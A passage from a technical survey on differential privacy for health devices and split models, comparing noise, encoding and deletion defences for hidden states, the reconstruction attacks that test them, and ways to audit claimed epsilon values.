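Here r = 1, so changing one second of data changes every later total by the same amount, and b/√(1 − r²) is infinite. Over one day (86,400 seconds), the noise added separately to each total would have to be about 1,100 irregular seconds at ε = 1.

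Dwork and colleagues' solution divides time into halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and gives each block its own noise value. Any moment in the day belongs to only about 17 blocks, so each total contains about 17 noise values. With Gaussian noise, these add up to about 63 irregular seconds. That could be acceptable for a wearer with thousands of irregular seconds, but it would hide a short episode.

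Their counter stays private if an attacker sees its memory once. They proved that if a counter is to stay private when an attacker sees its memory k times, its error must grow at least as fast as √k.

Feldman and colleagues considered an intruder who can inspect a device's memory after every update, such as the next user of a shared computer. Their method counts how many devices ever recorded a certain event, and it has to hide everything a user did on the device. A clinic that lends the same monitor to one patient after another has a similar problem, although wiping the memory between patients would solve most of it.

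With noise alone, protecting the memory over T steps provably makes the error about √T times as large. The heart monitor's state has the same problem. To hide all of a wearer's data from someone who reads every state for a day, the noise added inside the loop would have to be about 250 in each number of the state, compared with a signal of 1.

Encryption avoids this drawback for simple counts. The device holds a public key that can encrypt but not decrypt, and the server holds the matching private key. The device stores an encrypted value and re-scrambles it at each step, so an intruder can't tell whether the value inside has changed. Feldman and colleagues showed that this method adds no significant error.

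The method is hard to apply to a recurrent network, which needs its old state to calculate the next one. The watch could use fully homomorphic encryption to do this without decrypting the state, but Feldman and colleagues reject that approach even for their much simpler counts because of the memory and time it takes. In practice, the watch needs its own decryption key, and anyone who obtains that key can decrypt the saved state.

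### Getting more from the same privacy budget

Le Ny and Pappas also found a better place to add noise in a linear filter. They split the filter into two parts that reproduce the original when applied in sequence, and add the noise between them. The first part spreads each event over a few steps, and the second smooths the noise.

For the heart monitor's linear recurrence, the best split lowers the noise from 0.86 to about 0.54 at the same event-level guarantee. In one of Le Ny and Pappas's examples, with yes-or-no inputs, adding noise to the input gave a mean squared error of about 30. The split filter reduced the error to 5.8, and also using known statistics of the signal reduced it to 4.6.

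This split doesn't work for a gated network, because its gates change with the data. A manufacturer could instead use a state-space model with fixed decay rates, which is linear, and put the nonlinear layers on the server.

The server can also account for the noise in its estimates. Le Ny and Pappas simulated a server estimating the average speed of 200 vehicles that added noise to their reported positions. The server's typical error was almost 26 kilometres per hour when it ignored the noise, and 0.31 kilometres per hour when it treated the noise as extra measurement error. However, the privacy guarantee was weak (δ = 0.05), and the estimate was an average over many people.

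For the heart monitor, the equivalent is to train the server's layers on noisy states. This uses no more of the wearer's privacy budget, because the server's calculation is post-processing. But a server that averages out noise reacts more slowly. The speed estimate took more than a minute to settle, and a heart monitor with the same delay could miss a short run of irregular beats.

### The missing experiment

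*LSTMSPLIT* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) appears to have tested noisy recurrent states on heart signals. It divided a two-layer LSTM between clients and a server. The model sorted the heartbeats used in the 2020 split-learning study into the same five types. Without noise, its accuracy was between 91.8% and 98.5%, depending on the number of clients.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model also achieves good accuracy when the clients add differentially private noise to the states, but they left those results out for lack of space. They don't give an ε, a clipping limit or a sensitivity either, so readers can't use the claim to choose settings.

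A rough calculation gives reason for doubt. Each heartbeat has 128 time steps, and each layer has 200 units. If the client sends the hidden state at every step, as a second LSTM layer would normally require, the server receives 25,600 numbers between −1 and 1. Without clipping or a proven r, two such lists can be up to 320 apart. Hiding one heartbeat at ε = 1 would then require adding noise of about 1,200 to each number.

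During training, each client also goes through its data 200 times and sends new states each time, so the privacy loss accumulates. If the noise gives ε = 1 for one pass, the total ε after 200 passes is about 23. The clients also send the server the correct type of each heartbeat without noise, so the server learns the diagnosis however well the states are protected.

The accuracy claim could still be true if ε is large, or if the noise is scaled to the observed data instead of the worst case. Neither would provide the protection readers expect from the term "differential privacy".

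Other published results for noisy recurrent states on medical signals are hard to find, and there may be none. The closest comparison is the experiment by Abuadbba and colleagues with a convolutional model, in which adding enough noise to hide the signal cut accuracy by about half.

*Enhancing Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Differentially Private Split Learning* (2023) reports more encouraging results. In its experiments, which included ECGs, adding noise at a deeper layer preserved more accuracy for the same reduction in leakage. But the experiments measured leakage by distance correlation, which can make a hidden state look safer than it is. A manufacturer that wants to know how much accuracy a model loses when its recurrent state is made private will have to run its own experiment, with a fixed clipping limit and a network trained with the noise.

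## Protecting hidden states that must be sent to a server

If a watch or phone can't finish a calculation itself, it has to send the server a hidden state. Adding enough noise to hide everything about the user leaves almost nothing the server can use, so researchers have looked for an encoding that keeps what the server needs and hides the rest. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) proved in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* that no encoding, with or without noise, can both make people's data indistinguishable and stay useful.

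To see why, suppose the server can use the encoding to answer 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions, such as whether the wearer has atrial fibrillation or is over 60, and the answer to each is yes for half of all wearers. Two random wearers have about a one-in-a-million chance of sharing all 20 answers, so the answers alone tell almost any two people apart. The theorem also covers a server that sometimes answers incorrectly. The attack gets stronger as the server becomes more accurate and as the encoding supports more questions.

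The proofs concern data encoded for training. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) applies the same limit to inference, where the server also has to get its answers from the encoding.

Carlini and colleagues also broke InstaHide, an encoding for training images that had won a Bell Labs Prize. InstaHide blends each private image with several others and randomly flips the signs of the pixel values. The attackers took absolute values, which made the flips irrelevant, and trained a network to recognise encodings that shared a source image. They then grouped the encodings by source image and solved for each original. From 5,000 encodings of 100 images, they recovered nearly identical copies of all 100. Blending more images into each encoding made the attack stronger.

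### Limiting the reconstruction error

A weaker aim is to stop the server from reconstructing patients' data, even if it can still tell patients apart. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) derives a lower bound on the average squared error of any reconstruction, including by attacks not yet invented. The bound holds even if the attacker knows everything about the device's layers except the random noise.

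The device adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number in the hidden state. Let J be the table of how much each of those numbers changes when each input value rises slightly. For d input values, the leakage L is

L = (sum of the squares of all entries in J) / (dσ²)

averaged over typical inputs. It is high when small changes in the input move the state a long way compared with the noise. The bound is then

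mean squared error ≥ 1/(L + P)

where P measures how much the attacker knows about typical inputs beforehand.

Suppose a watch doubles the wearer's heart rate and adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. A change of one beat per minute moves the result by 2, so L = 2²/10² = 0.04. If heart rates in the population follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, P = 1/10² = 0.01. The attacker's mean squared error is at least 1/(L + P) = 1/0.05 = 20, so the typical error is at least about 4.5 beats per minute. Without the watch's message, the typical error would be 10.

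Maeng and colleagues used L to set the noise in an image classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The table gives the classifier's accuracy, which was 92.7% without noise.

| Where the device's part ends | 1/L | Noise alone | Noise and a redesigned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 10.7% | 74.4% |
| Early | 100 | 10.1% | 58.0% |
| Middle | 10 | 22.1% | 91.4% |
| Middle | 100 | 12.9% | 84.3% |
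| Late | 10 | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Late | 100 | 33.5% | 87.6% |

The redesign trained the model with noise, compressed the hidden state into fewer channels and penalised states that would need a lot of noise. InfoDecom, another defence for images, also removes redundant information before adding noise. The redesign doesn't always help. When a film-review sentiment model was split late, it reached 90.3% accuracy with noise alone at 1/L = 10, but only 83.0% with the redesign.

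### Two directions, two answers

Maeng's formula averages the leakage over all directions before calculating the error. Hwang and colleagues calculate the error in each direction and then average the errors, which gives a tighter bound. Suppose the input has two directions with leakages of 100 and 1, and the attacker has no prior knowledge:

- Averaging the leakage first gives 2/(100 + 1) ≈ 0.02.
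- Averaging the errors gives ½ × (1/100 + 1/1) = 0.505.

Both are valid lower bounds on the attacker's error, but the newer one is about 25 times as high because it accounts for the model almost discarding one direction. However, the attacker's error in the other direction can still be as low as 0.01. If that direction separates atrial fibrillation from a normal rhythm, the higher bound doesn't mean the diagnosis is any better protected.

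Another version of the bound doesn't require noise. If the device's layers always discard the same directions, the attacker has to use prior knowledge to guess the input along those directions, which sets a minimum error. But a nonlinear network may discard different directions for different inputs, and then the bound can fall to zero. The heart monitor's 64-number state may therefore have a bound of zero, even though it's too small to hold a minute of pulse readings.

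The new bounds held in every test that Hwang and colleagues ran, on artificial data, handwritten digits and small photographs. They were often loose for deeper layers, where the real attacks did much worse than the bounds allowed. None of the tests used medical signals.

### What an average error leaves unprotected

A bound on the average error does little to limit the worst case. The average is over patients and over the signal, so the error can be far lower for some patients or some parts of a recording. If a ten-minute heart recording contains ten seconds of atrial fibrillation, an attacker could reconstruct those ten seconds perfectly, guess the rest, and still have about 98% of the average error they would have from guessing everything.

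The guarantee does not cover attribute inference, as Maeng and colleagues acknowledge. In their late split at 1/L = 10, the server still classified 92.4% of the photographs correctly. If the classes were diagnoses, a server with that accuracy would correctly infer most patients' diagnoses.

The bound also depends on a good estimate of P. Real data has no simple formula, so researchers estimate P with a trained model. If the estimate understates what the attacker knows, the bound will be too high. This appears to have happened in one of Maeng and colleagues' tests, where an attack's error was lower than the supposed minimum.

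A low error doesn't always mean a leak. Hwang and colleagues point out that an attacker can get a fairly low error on handwritten digits by drawing white squiggles on a black background. They extended their bounds to a measure of visual similarity closer to human judgement, but those bounds were looser and barely changed as the state got smaller. The original bounds are most useful when the error has a direct meaning, as with a patient's weight or height.

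### 1,536 ways to add noise

Bell tested whether carefully placed Gaussian noise could protect a language model's hidden states while keeping the model usable. The server received one state per passage, from the last token at a single layer. The attacker, who knew how the noise was distributed, had to pick the right passage from a bank that included 50,000 wrong ones. Bell measured utility by how often the model's top next-token prediction stayed the same after the noisy state replaced the original.

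The experiment tested different shapes and amounts of noise on 32 combinations of model and layer across five public models. **None of the 1,536 settings kept the model's top choice at least half the time while holding the best attacker's success rate to 50% or less.** These standards are low, since a medical assistant could meet them even if the noise changed every second word and the defence failed for every second patient. When Bell lowered the requirement for keeping the top choice to 20%, still no setting met both standards. At 10%, three did, all in early layers of GPT-2 Small.

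One defence that had looked promising concentrated the noise in 128 directions where the hidden states of different passages differ a lot but the model's output changes little. On Mistral 7B, an attacker who picked the passage with the closest state was right only 7% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for other noise shapes that disturbed the output equally. The defence had little practical value, however, because the noise disturbed the output so much that the tokens the original model favoured typically kept about a thousandth of their probability.

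An attacker who knew which directions contained noise defeated the defence by giving those directions almost no weight and comparing the states in the others. The attacker was right 100% of the time at every noise level.

For example, suppose passage A has the state (2, 1) and passage B has (9, 3). The device adds noise of 8 to only the first number of A's state and sends (10, 1) to the server. B's state is closer to this by ordinary distance, but an attacker who knows that only the first number is noisy can compare the second number, which matches A exactly.

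### Noise in proportion to what the model ignores

A safer approach puts some noise in every number, with more in those that matter less to the output. For each number i in the state, let F_i measure how strongly a small change in it alters the model's predictions. (This is Fisher information again, but for the server's half of the model instead of the device's.) Diagonal inverse-Fisher noise has the variance

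2K/(dF_i)

where d is now the length of the state and K is the total change in the output that the designer will accept. The expected cost of the noise in each number is ½ × F_i × 2K/(dF_i) = K/d, so every number uses an equal share of the budget. With K = 1 and two numbers whose F values are 100 and 1, the noise has standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, and each costs 0.5.

At a noise setting of σ = 5, only this kind of noise held the best attacker to 0.1% in all 32 combinations of model and layer. Bell also tested it against an attacker who received a noisy state for every token. For each defence, Bell trained a separate network on states with that kind of noise to turn them back into text. The table gives the results for 500 passages of 32 tokens, from layer 6 of GPT-2 Small.

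| Noise | Passages recovered exactly | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Equal in every number, σ = 5 | 22.6% | 95.3% |
| Diagonal inverse-Fisher, σ = 5 | 0% | 1.1% |

The last two rows are not directly comparable, because σ means something different in each. In the inverse-Fisher formula, σ² is 2K/d, so with 768 numbers in the state, σ = 5 corresponds to K = 9,600. In a similar model that Bell trained, equal noise at σ = 5 would give a K of only about 2.5 by the same formula. The formula is accurate only for small disturbances, but the gap is so wide that the inverse-Fisher noise almost certainly destroyed the output. The experiment shows that this noise can stop a strong attacker, but not that a patient would still get a useful answer.

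Bell also proved why larger models are hard to protect this way. For any shape of Gaussian noise, some difference between two states barely affects the output but stands out clearly from the noise. For a state of 4,096 numbers and K = 1, such a difference can be about 45 times the noise's standard deviation. The proof rules out Gaussian noise that is safe for every possible pair of states and has little effect on the output. It doesn't by itself explain why all 1,536 settings failed, because real passages may not differ in exactly that way.

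### Redesigning the model

Bell instead changes the model so that most of each hidden state hardly affects the output. In the split-memory transformer, each hidden state has 768 numbers, with 64 or 128 in a narrow trunk and the rest in a wide memory. The trunk passes information freely to the memory, but the memory can influence the trunk only through a gate that starts almost closed. The model predicts the next token from the trunk alone, so a designer can add heavy noise to the memory with little harm to the model's predictions.

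Bell measured how much more the best-shaped noise weakens the attacker's signal than evenly spread noise that degrades the output by the same amount. The improvement was a factor of 21 to 33 in a model with a 64-number trunk, compared with 1.1 to 1.3 in an ordinary model of the same size. At three layers, a split-memory model met both standards that the 1,536 settings had missed.

The redesign made the language model much worse. Perplexity rose from about 69 to about 437 with the 64-number trunk. Bell's utility score doesn't count this loss, because it compares a model's noisy predictions with its own noise-free ones. In models of 30 million to 1 billion weights, trained on a fixed amount of text, the redesign multiplied perplexity by between 3 and 9. The benefit also varied a lot between training runs, with improvement factors of 10, 16 and 32 in three runs of one design.

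Most of these results concern one state from one layer, computed from Wikipedia-style text. Bell used no clinical data and didn't test noise on a complete KV cache. Rounding the states or randomly dropping numbers might work better than Gaussian noise, but Bell left both for later work. The only non-Gaussian method in the study, a trained compression of the state, also failed to meet both standards in all 44 settings.

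### Noise and deletion on medical messages

Fan and colleagues tested defences on the patient-doctor messages that their ActInv attack had recovered almost perfectly. Their own defence, PriPert, sets some of the values in each hidden state to zero. Ordinary sparsification removes the smallest values, but PriPert uses gradients from the model layers on the device to choose the values whose removal should cause the largest errors in a reconstruction.

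The table gives results for the smallest Qwen3 model, with five blocks on the device. Another language model, GPT-4o, graded the answers from 0 to 4 on five criteria, and the last column is the average.

| Defence | Attack precision | Attack recall | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, variance 0.0001 | 99.7% | 98.6% | 2.58 |
| Noise, variance 0.1 | 96.8% | 90.8% | 2.10 |
| Noise, variance 1 | 4.1% | 2.7% | 0.92 |
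| Smallest 50% deleted | 96.9% | 91.2% | 1.89 |
| Smallest 90% deleted | 40.8% | 28.9% | 0.58 |
| PriPert, 50% deleted | 49.4% | 36.3% | 2.17 |
| PriPert, 90% deleted | 8.2% | 4.4% | 1.52 |

Ordinary noise gave little protection until it was strong enough to ruin the answers. PriPert at 50% offers a much better tradeoff between privacy and answer quality, but the average score obscures a weakness in its medical answers. They scored 2.66 for style but only 1.48 for accuracy and 0.85 for completeness, on a scale where 1 means significant deficiencies. With the 30-billion-weight model, accuracy was 2.68, and the attack still recovered 44% of the tokens.

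PriPert took 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a desktop graphics card, compared with about one second for the simpler defences. A phone would presumably take longer.

Fan and colleagues argue that ActInv is already an adaptive attack, because it compares states by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them), which they describe as insensitive to zeros. But zeros can still affect cosine similarity. Suppose the true state is (3, 4, 1) and PriPert deletes the middle number, so the server receives (3, 0, 1). The cosine similarity between the received state and the true one is 0.62, because the 4 still counts towards the true state's length. A wrong candidate with the state (3, 0, 0) scores 0.95, so ActInv would move towards that candidate instead.

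An attacker who compared only the positions that were not deleted would find that the true state matches them exactly. At 50% deletion, hundreds of numbers per token remain, while identifying a token takes about 17 bits. The choice of positions may leak something too, since it depends on the message. PriPert also roughly halved the success of two earlier attacks that match hidden states, but neither was designed to ignore the deleted numbers. Until someone tests an attack that does, PriPert's figures are best read as results against attackers who don't account for the deletion.

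### Noise on each word

In *HiddenEcho* (Li, Li and Yang, 2026), the phone adds noise to each token's embedding before sending it to the server, which runs the rest of the model. This is a form of local differential privacy in which the guarantee weakens as the distance between two embeddings grows, like the one Tian and Tandon propose for inputs. For two embeddings a distance D apart, the probability of any result can differ by a factor of at most e^(ηD).

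A value of η is hard to interpret without knowing the typical distances between embeddings. If two words' embeddings are 0.1 apart, η = 100 allows the probability of a given output to differ between them by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The guarantee also covers one token at a time, so the bound on privacy loss for a whole message grows with its length.

The noise gets larger as it passes through the server's layers. To correct for this, the server sends some of its hidden states back, and a small network on the phone combines them with the original embeddings to make the final prediction. The correction doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee at inference, because the server still receives only noisy embeddings. It also keeps the prediction on the phone.

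The table gives the AUC for a model with 1.5 billion weights at η = 100.

| Task | No noise | Noise alone | HiddenEcho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 0.976 | 0.596 | 0.857 |
| Topic of a news article | 0.998 | 0.648 | 0.732 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 0.920 | 0.551 | 0.660 |

For financial sentiment, relaxing η from 100 to 6,000 raised HiddenEcho's AUC only from 0.857 to 0.866. This suggests that the phone's network gets much of its accuracy from the clean text, which it has regardless of η. On news topics, the same change raised AUC from 0.732 to 0.951, so the server's contribution mattered there. A designer should check how well the phone's network does alone before paying for a server.

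The inversion attack matched each noisy embedding to the nearest word in the vocabulary. It recovered between 1% and 3% of the text at η = 100 and between 11% and 18% at η = 6,000. This attack doesn't use context, so a stronger attacker could take several nearby candidates for each position and use a language model to find a sequence that makes sense. Li and colleagues also trained a classifier to infer an author's age and education from the noisy embeddings, which is closer to what a patient might worry about. Their formal guarantee doesn't cover training, when the phone also sends gradients to the server.

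### Taking out the symptoms

*PrivacyRestore* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) protects only the parts of a message that the user considers private. In the message "I was diagnosed with HIV, and lately I've had a fever", for example, the user marks "HIV" and "a fever". The phone deletes them and sends the rest as ordinary text, along with a single noisy vector that represents the missing words.

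The server trains a restoration vector, which is a list of numbers, for each common type of symptom and sends the vectors to every phone. The phone combines the vectors for the words deleted from the message, giving more weight to important words, then scales the result to length 1 and adds noise. The server adds this noisy vector to the outputs of selected attention heads while it processes the incomplete message.

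The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly on two medical datasets.

| Method | Pri-DDXPlus | Pri-NLICE |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 64.9% | 80.3% |
| Symptoms deleted | 33.6% | 27.1% |
| Noise on every word | 28.8% | 29.1% |
| Noise on the symptoms only | 44.7% | 30.0% |
| PrivacyRestore | 63.0% | 62.2% |

The privacy guarantee is 2ε no matter how many symptoms the user deletes, because vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart and the phone sends only one. If noise is instead added to each word separately, ε grows with every word.

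A fixed guarantee can still be weak. In n dimensions, this kind of noise has an average length of n/ε. For a vector of 1,000 numbers, ε = 1 produces noise about 1,000 times as long as the vector. The noise matches the vector's length only when ε is 1,000, and a guarantee of 2,000 is worthless in theory. The model may tolerate noise longer than the vector, but results this good probably needed an ε that guarantees very little.

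Zeng and colleagues ran inversion and attribute inference attacks on the vector and the incomplete message, and the attacks recovered less than they did from the other protected versions. However, part of their security argument relies on the attacker not having the model's weights or knowing which attention heads it uses. The server's operator has the weights, knows the heads, and also has the restoration vectors. The operator could compare the noisy vector with those of likely symptom combinations, which is much easier than reconstructing text from scratch.

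The operator can also read the reply. The deleted words appeared in only about 3% of the outputs on Pri-DDXPlus, but the server picked the right diagnosis 63% of the time, so the operator can often learn the diagnosis without seeing the symptoms. PrivacyRestore protects better against someone who steals the incoming messages than against a curious operator.

### Secret shuffles

Some designers try to avoid losing accuracy by scrambling the hidden state instead of adding noise. For example, the device can shuffle the order of the state's numbers. For a state of 4,096 numbers, the number of possible orders has more than 13,000 digits, so an attacker cannot try them all.

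An attacker can get around shuffling without trying any of the possible orders, because sorting the values gives the same list however they were shuffled. Shuffling (0.3, −1.2, 0.7) might give (0.7, 0.3, −1.2), but sorting either list gives (−1.2, 0.3, 0.7). An attacker with the model's weights can run each candidate token through the device's layers, sort the resulting values and compare them with the sorted values from the device. Two different tokens are very unlikely to produce the same 4,096 values, so the token-by-token search works almost as well as it does without shuffling, even if the device uses a new shuffle for every message.

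InstaHide's sign flips failed for the same reason, since taking absolute values removes their effect just as sorting removes the effect of reordering. Scrambling with a secret network is more complicated, but Maeng and colleagues note that an attacker who sees enough inputs with their encodings can work out the secret. Any customer of a health app could collect such pairs by using the app.

### Why the findings disagree

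Much of the disagreement comes from the attacks.

| Defence | The server's task | Result of the attack | Attack designed around the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in 128 directions (Bell) | Predict the next token | 7% of passages identified | No |
| The same | Predict the next token | 100% identified | Yes |
| Inverse-Fisher noise (Bell) | Predict the next token | No passages recovered | Yes |
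| PriPert, 50% deleted (Fan and colleagues) | Answer medical questions | 36% of tokens recovered | Only in part |
| HiddenEcho, η = 100 (Li and colleagues) | Sort texts into classes | 1% to 3% of the text recovered | No |
| PrivacyRestore (Zeng and colleagues) | Choose a diagnosis | Less recovered than from other defences | Standard attacks |

Bell's main attacker also had an easier task than ActInv. It chose from a list that contained the right passage, while ActInv had to rebuild a message without a list. The easier task is still realistic, because a hospital's server may hold a patient's earlier records, and an operator who wants to link a new state to one of them can use those records as the list.

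How much detail the server needs also depends on its task. Predicting the next token requires fine detail about the text, because GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Sorting heartbeats into five types requires much less, so a medical classifier can discard more of the input and tolerate more noise. Maeng and colleagues' ten-class image classifier lost little accuracy in the later splits. Bell's result is therefore weaker evidence about a heart monitor than about a medical chatbot.

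The two split-learning studies that added noise to ECG states, from 2020 and 2023, don't show how much of an ECG an attacker who trained on noisy states could rebuild.

A simpler task makes reconstruction harder, but the server still learns the task's answer unless the device makes the final prediction, as in HiddenEcho. Even then, the manufacturer would have to train an attack model on the states the watch sends to check whether they reveal the diagnosis.

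## Testing the pipeline and stating its guarantees

A proof of differential privacy applies to an algorithm on paper. The code in a heart-monitoring watch may not implement that algorithm correctly, and the watch may also send out data that nobody thought to protect. Testers can find such problems by attacking the watch, although an attack may fail only because it was weak.

### Setting up the tests

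An evaluation should begin with a written description of each attacker, because a hidden state that is safe from one attacker may be readable to another. For the heart monitor, there are at least three:

- An operator of the manufacturer's server has the model's weights, every state that a watch has sent and the account it came from.
- Someone who steals the search index of nightly embeddings has no account names, but may know a few of the wearers.
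- A customer can copy the weights off a watch and use it to produce as many pairs of pulse recordings and states as they like.

The testers then list every released object. They work from a finished watch because design documents leave out accidental releases. They can record everything the watch and phone transmit for a week, force a crash, and restore a backup. If one attacker could see several objects, the testers should attack them together, because a run of consecutive hidden states can reveal readings that no single state does.

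The testers run inversion and attribute inference attacks on each object that carries the wearer's data, and try to identify which wearer it came from. They run membership inference on the model. Each attack must be tested on people whose data was not used to train it.

Every result needs a comparison with guessing. If 10% of wearers have atrial fibrillation, a probe that always answers no is 90% accurate without using the hidden states at all. For inversion, the equivalent guess is the same typical heartbeat for everyone.

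The attack also has to work on unprotected data. If it can't recover anything from states without noise, its failure on noisy ones isn't evidence that the noise protects them. Tonekaboni and colleagues checked their probe this way, using artificial patient histories in which they knew what the model had memorised.

The testers then use full knowledge of the defence to retrain the attacks on protected states and repeat them. This raised Bell's success rate against one defence from 7% to 100%.

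Testers should measure clinical accuracy at the same settings they use to test attacks. Otherwise, a manufacturer could truthfully report that an attack fails with noise of 7.5 and that the monitor is accurate with noise of 0.37, even though no wearer would get both that privacy and that accuracy.

### What each metric measures

| Question | Metric | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Did the attacker recover the whole message? | Exact match | Almost complete recoveries |
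| How much of the wording leaked? | Token accuracy | Whether the missing word was "the" or "HIV" |
| How close is the redrawn signal? | Waveform error | Whether the diagnosis is still visible |
| Can the attacker tell whose data it is? | Re-identification rate | How many people the attacker had to choose from |
| Can the attacker learn one fact? | AUC of a probe | The patients about whom the probe is almost certain |
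| Did this patient's record train the model? | Members found at a fixed, low rate of false alarms | Patients unlike those in the test |

Exact-match rates can make a serious leak look small. If an attack has a 99% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, it recovers a 112-token message exactly only 32% of the time. At 95% per token, exact recovery falls to 0.3%, although a reader would still understand nearly every message. For medical text, a separate count of the drug names, doses and diagnoses the attack recovers is useful.

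Waveform error has a similar problem. A reconstructed ECG that is slightly delayed scores badly even if a cardiologist could diagnose from it. Testers can run an ordinary rhythm detector on the original and the reconstruction, and count how often the two diagnoses agree.

A re-identification rate means little without the size of the group. Suppose an attack has a 0.1% chance of confusing the target with any one other person. It would pick the right person about 90% of the time among 109 people, but almost never among 10,000.

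Averages also hide the patients who are worst off. For example, a membership attack on 1,000 people, half of them in the training data, might identify ten members with certainty and guess about everyone else. Those ten people are fully exposed, and they may well be the ones with rare diseases, yet the attack's overall accuracy is 50.5%, barely better than chance. The testers should therefore report how many members the attack finds when it wrongly flags, say, one in 1,000 non-members, and give separate results for the most exposed 1% of patients and for small groups.

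Small tests can't rule out rare privacy failures. If an attack succeeds on none of 500 test patients, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, it would succeed on 6,000 of a million wearers.

### A test suite for health-record models

Tonekaboni and colleagues' study shows a good way to organise such tests. They ran six on EHRMamba2, a model that continues a patient's history code by code. They chose it partly because researchers can access its training data, the hospital database MIMIC-IV, and so could check what the model had memorised. The tests use only prompts and the model's responses, and they vary how much the attacker already knows about the patient, from nothing, to the patient's age, to the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record.

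| Test | What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Whether the model continues a record the way it really went | Closer with longer prompts, but the best matches were mostly routine laboratory tests |
| T2 | Whether it produces a sensitive diagnosis that the prompt left out | Never from age alone, sometimes from 10 or more codes |
| T3 | Whether a probe can find that diagnosis in the embedding | AUC of about 0.5, no better than chance |
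| T4 | Whether the model's confidence reveals membership | No significant difference between members and non-members |
| T5 | Whether a sensitive prediction changes when the age does | Little change at similar ages, larger changes at very different ones |
| T6 | Whether rare or elderly patients are more exposed | Two rare diagnosis codes led to worrying predictions |

In T2, the researchers sampled many continuations of each record and flagged a patient if more than 30% of them contained the sensitive diagnosis. With 50 codes in the prompt, this method found 1.8% of the patients with a stigmatised infection, 8.4% of those with substance abuse and 11.4% of those with a mental health condition. Its flags were correct 41% to 72% of the time, even though each kind of condition affected only 5% to 7% of patients.

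A correct prediction can come from medical knowledge. When one prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, the model predicted HIV, which a doctor might also suspect. Another prompt described only a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had briefly visited the emergency department. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations, and the researchers marked this case for further checks.

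T5 is meant to distinguish memorisation from patterns in the population. If the model stops predicting the diagnosis after a small change in the patient's age, it may have memorised that patient. But age also matters medically. In one example, the predicted chance of alcohol abuse fell for older patients, which could reflect a population pattern. Training one set of models with the patient's record and another without it, as Knolle and colleagues did, gives a clearer answer but takes far more computing.

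The T3 result is also less reassuring than it looks. Given the same 50 codes, the model predicted the sensitive diagnoses with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.75. It must have computed some information about those diagnoses, so a probe that scores 0.5 was probably too weak or was given the wrong numbers.

The suite tests privacy for the patients whose data trained the model. A manufacturer could reuse T3 for the people who wear the watch, but would have to interpret the result differently. If a probe can detect atrial fibrillation from a wearer's embedding, the embedding leaks health information whether or not the model has memorised anyone's data.

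### Testing a claimed epsilon

To audit a claim such as "ε = 1", testers can make up a conspicuous record, such as a perfectly regular pulse labelled as atrial fibrillation. They train many models with the record and many without it, then measure how well an attacker can tell which models were trained on it.

Let t be the share of models trained with the record that the attacker identifies correctly, and f the share of the others that the attacker wrongly accuses. Differential privacy requires t ≤ e^ε · f + δ, so

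ε ≥ ln((t − δ)/f)

Suppose there are 1,000 models of each kind, and the attacker correctly identifies 400 of one kind but mistakes 20 of the other for it. Then ε is at least ln(0.4/0.02), or about 3. Allowing for chance lowers this bound to about 2.5, which still disproves a claim of ε = 1.

**An audit can disprove a claimed ε but can't confirm it.** A weak attack would give a lower bound on ε near zero for any model. The number of models also limits how large a bound the audit can establish. Even if the attacker made no mistakes in those 2,000 guesses, the audit could show only that ε is at least 5.8, because the true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

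Training 2,000 models is too expensive for most products. Testers can instead create 1,000 different test records and toss a coin for each to decide whether to include it in a single training run. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, an attacker should guess at most about 73% of the coin tosses correctly. If an attacker gets 800 right, ε is at least about 1.2. This method usually gives a lower figure for ε than training many models would, and the included test records stay in the finished model.

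Testers have to plant data that matches the privacy unit. To check a guarantee for whole patients, they should plant made-up patients with 20 ECGs each, since planting a single ECG can't show that a patient with many ECGs has too much influence. This kind of audit could also catch coding errors, such as clipping the average gradient of a batch instead of each patient's gradient.

Auditing the noise that a watch adds takes much less computation because it requires no training. To test a claim of ε = 1 for one state, testers can run the watch's code a million times on each of the two most different states it allows. They then count how often the noisy results for each state pass a cut-off three standard deviations beyond the average for one of the two.

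| Noise in the code | Passes, first state | Passes, second state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,150 | 1,350 | 2.3 |
| Half the correct amount | 6,900 | 1,350 | 5.1 |

At ε = 1, the ratio can only slightly exceed 2.72, so the test easily exposes the mistake. But it wouldn't detect random numbers that an attacker can predict. It also relies on the two states being the farthest apart. If the guarantee depends on proven limits on how far data can move the state, testers can search for readings that break those limits, but only the proof shows that none exist.

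### What a privacy statement should contain

NIST Special Publication 800-226, a set of guidelines by Near and colleagues, was commissioned under a 2023 US executive order on AI. It arranges the things a buyer should check in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in turning the mathematics into working software. It is meant for people of all backgrounds, so it suits a hospital manager comparing two vendors.

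A complete statement for a health product needs at least the following:

- the privacy unit, and whether neighbouring datasets differ by adding, removing or replacing it
- ε and δ for that unit
- the number of releases that these figures cover, including trial runs and later updates
- where the noise goes in, and who can see the data before that
- the clipping limit or proof behind the sensitivity
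- everything outside the guarantee

With these details, a buyer can convert one vendor's figures into another's unit. Without them, a smaller ε may be the weaker guarantee.

Some phrases and omissions should make a buyer suspicious:

- **An ε with no unit.** It may cover one reading out of the millions that a wearer produces.
- **An ε "per query" or "per update" with no limit on their number.** The total can grow for as long as the customer keeps the watch.
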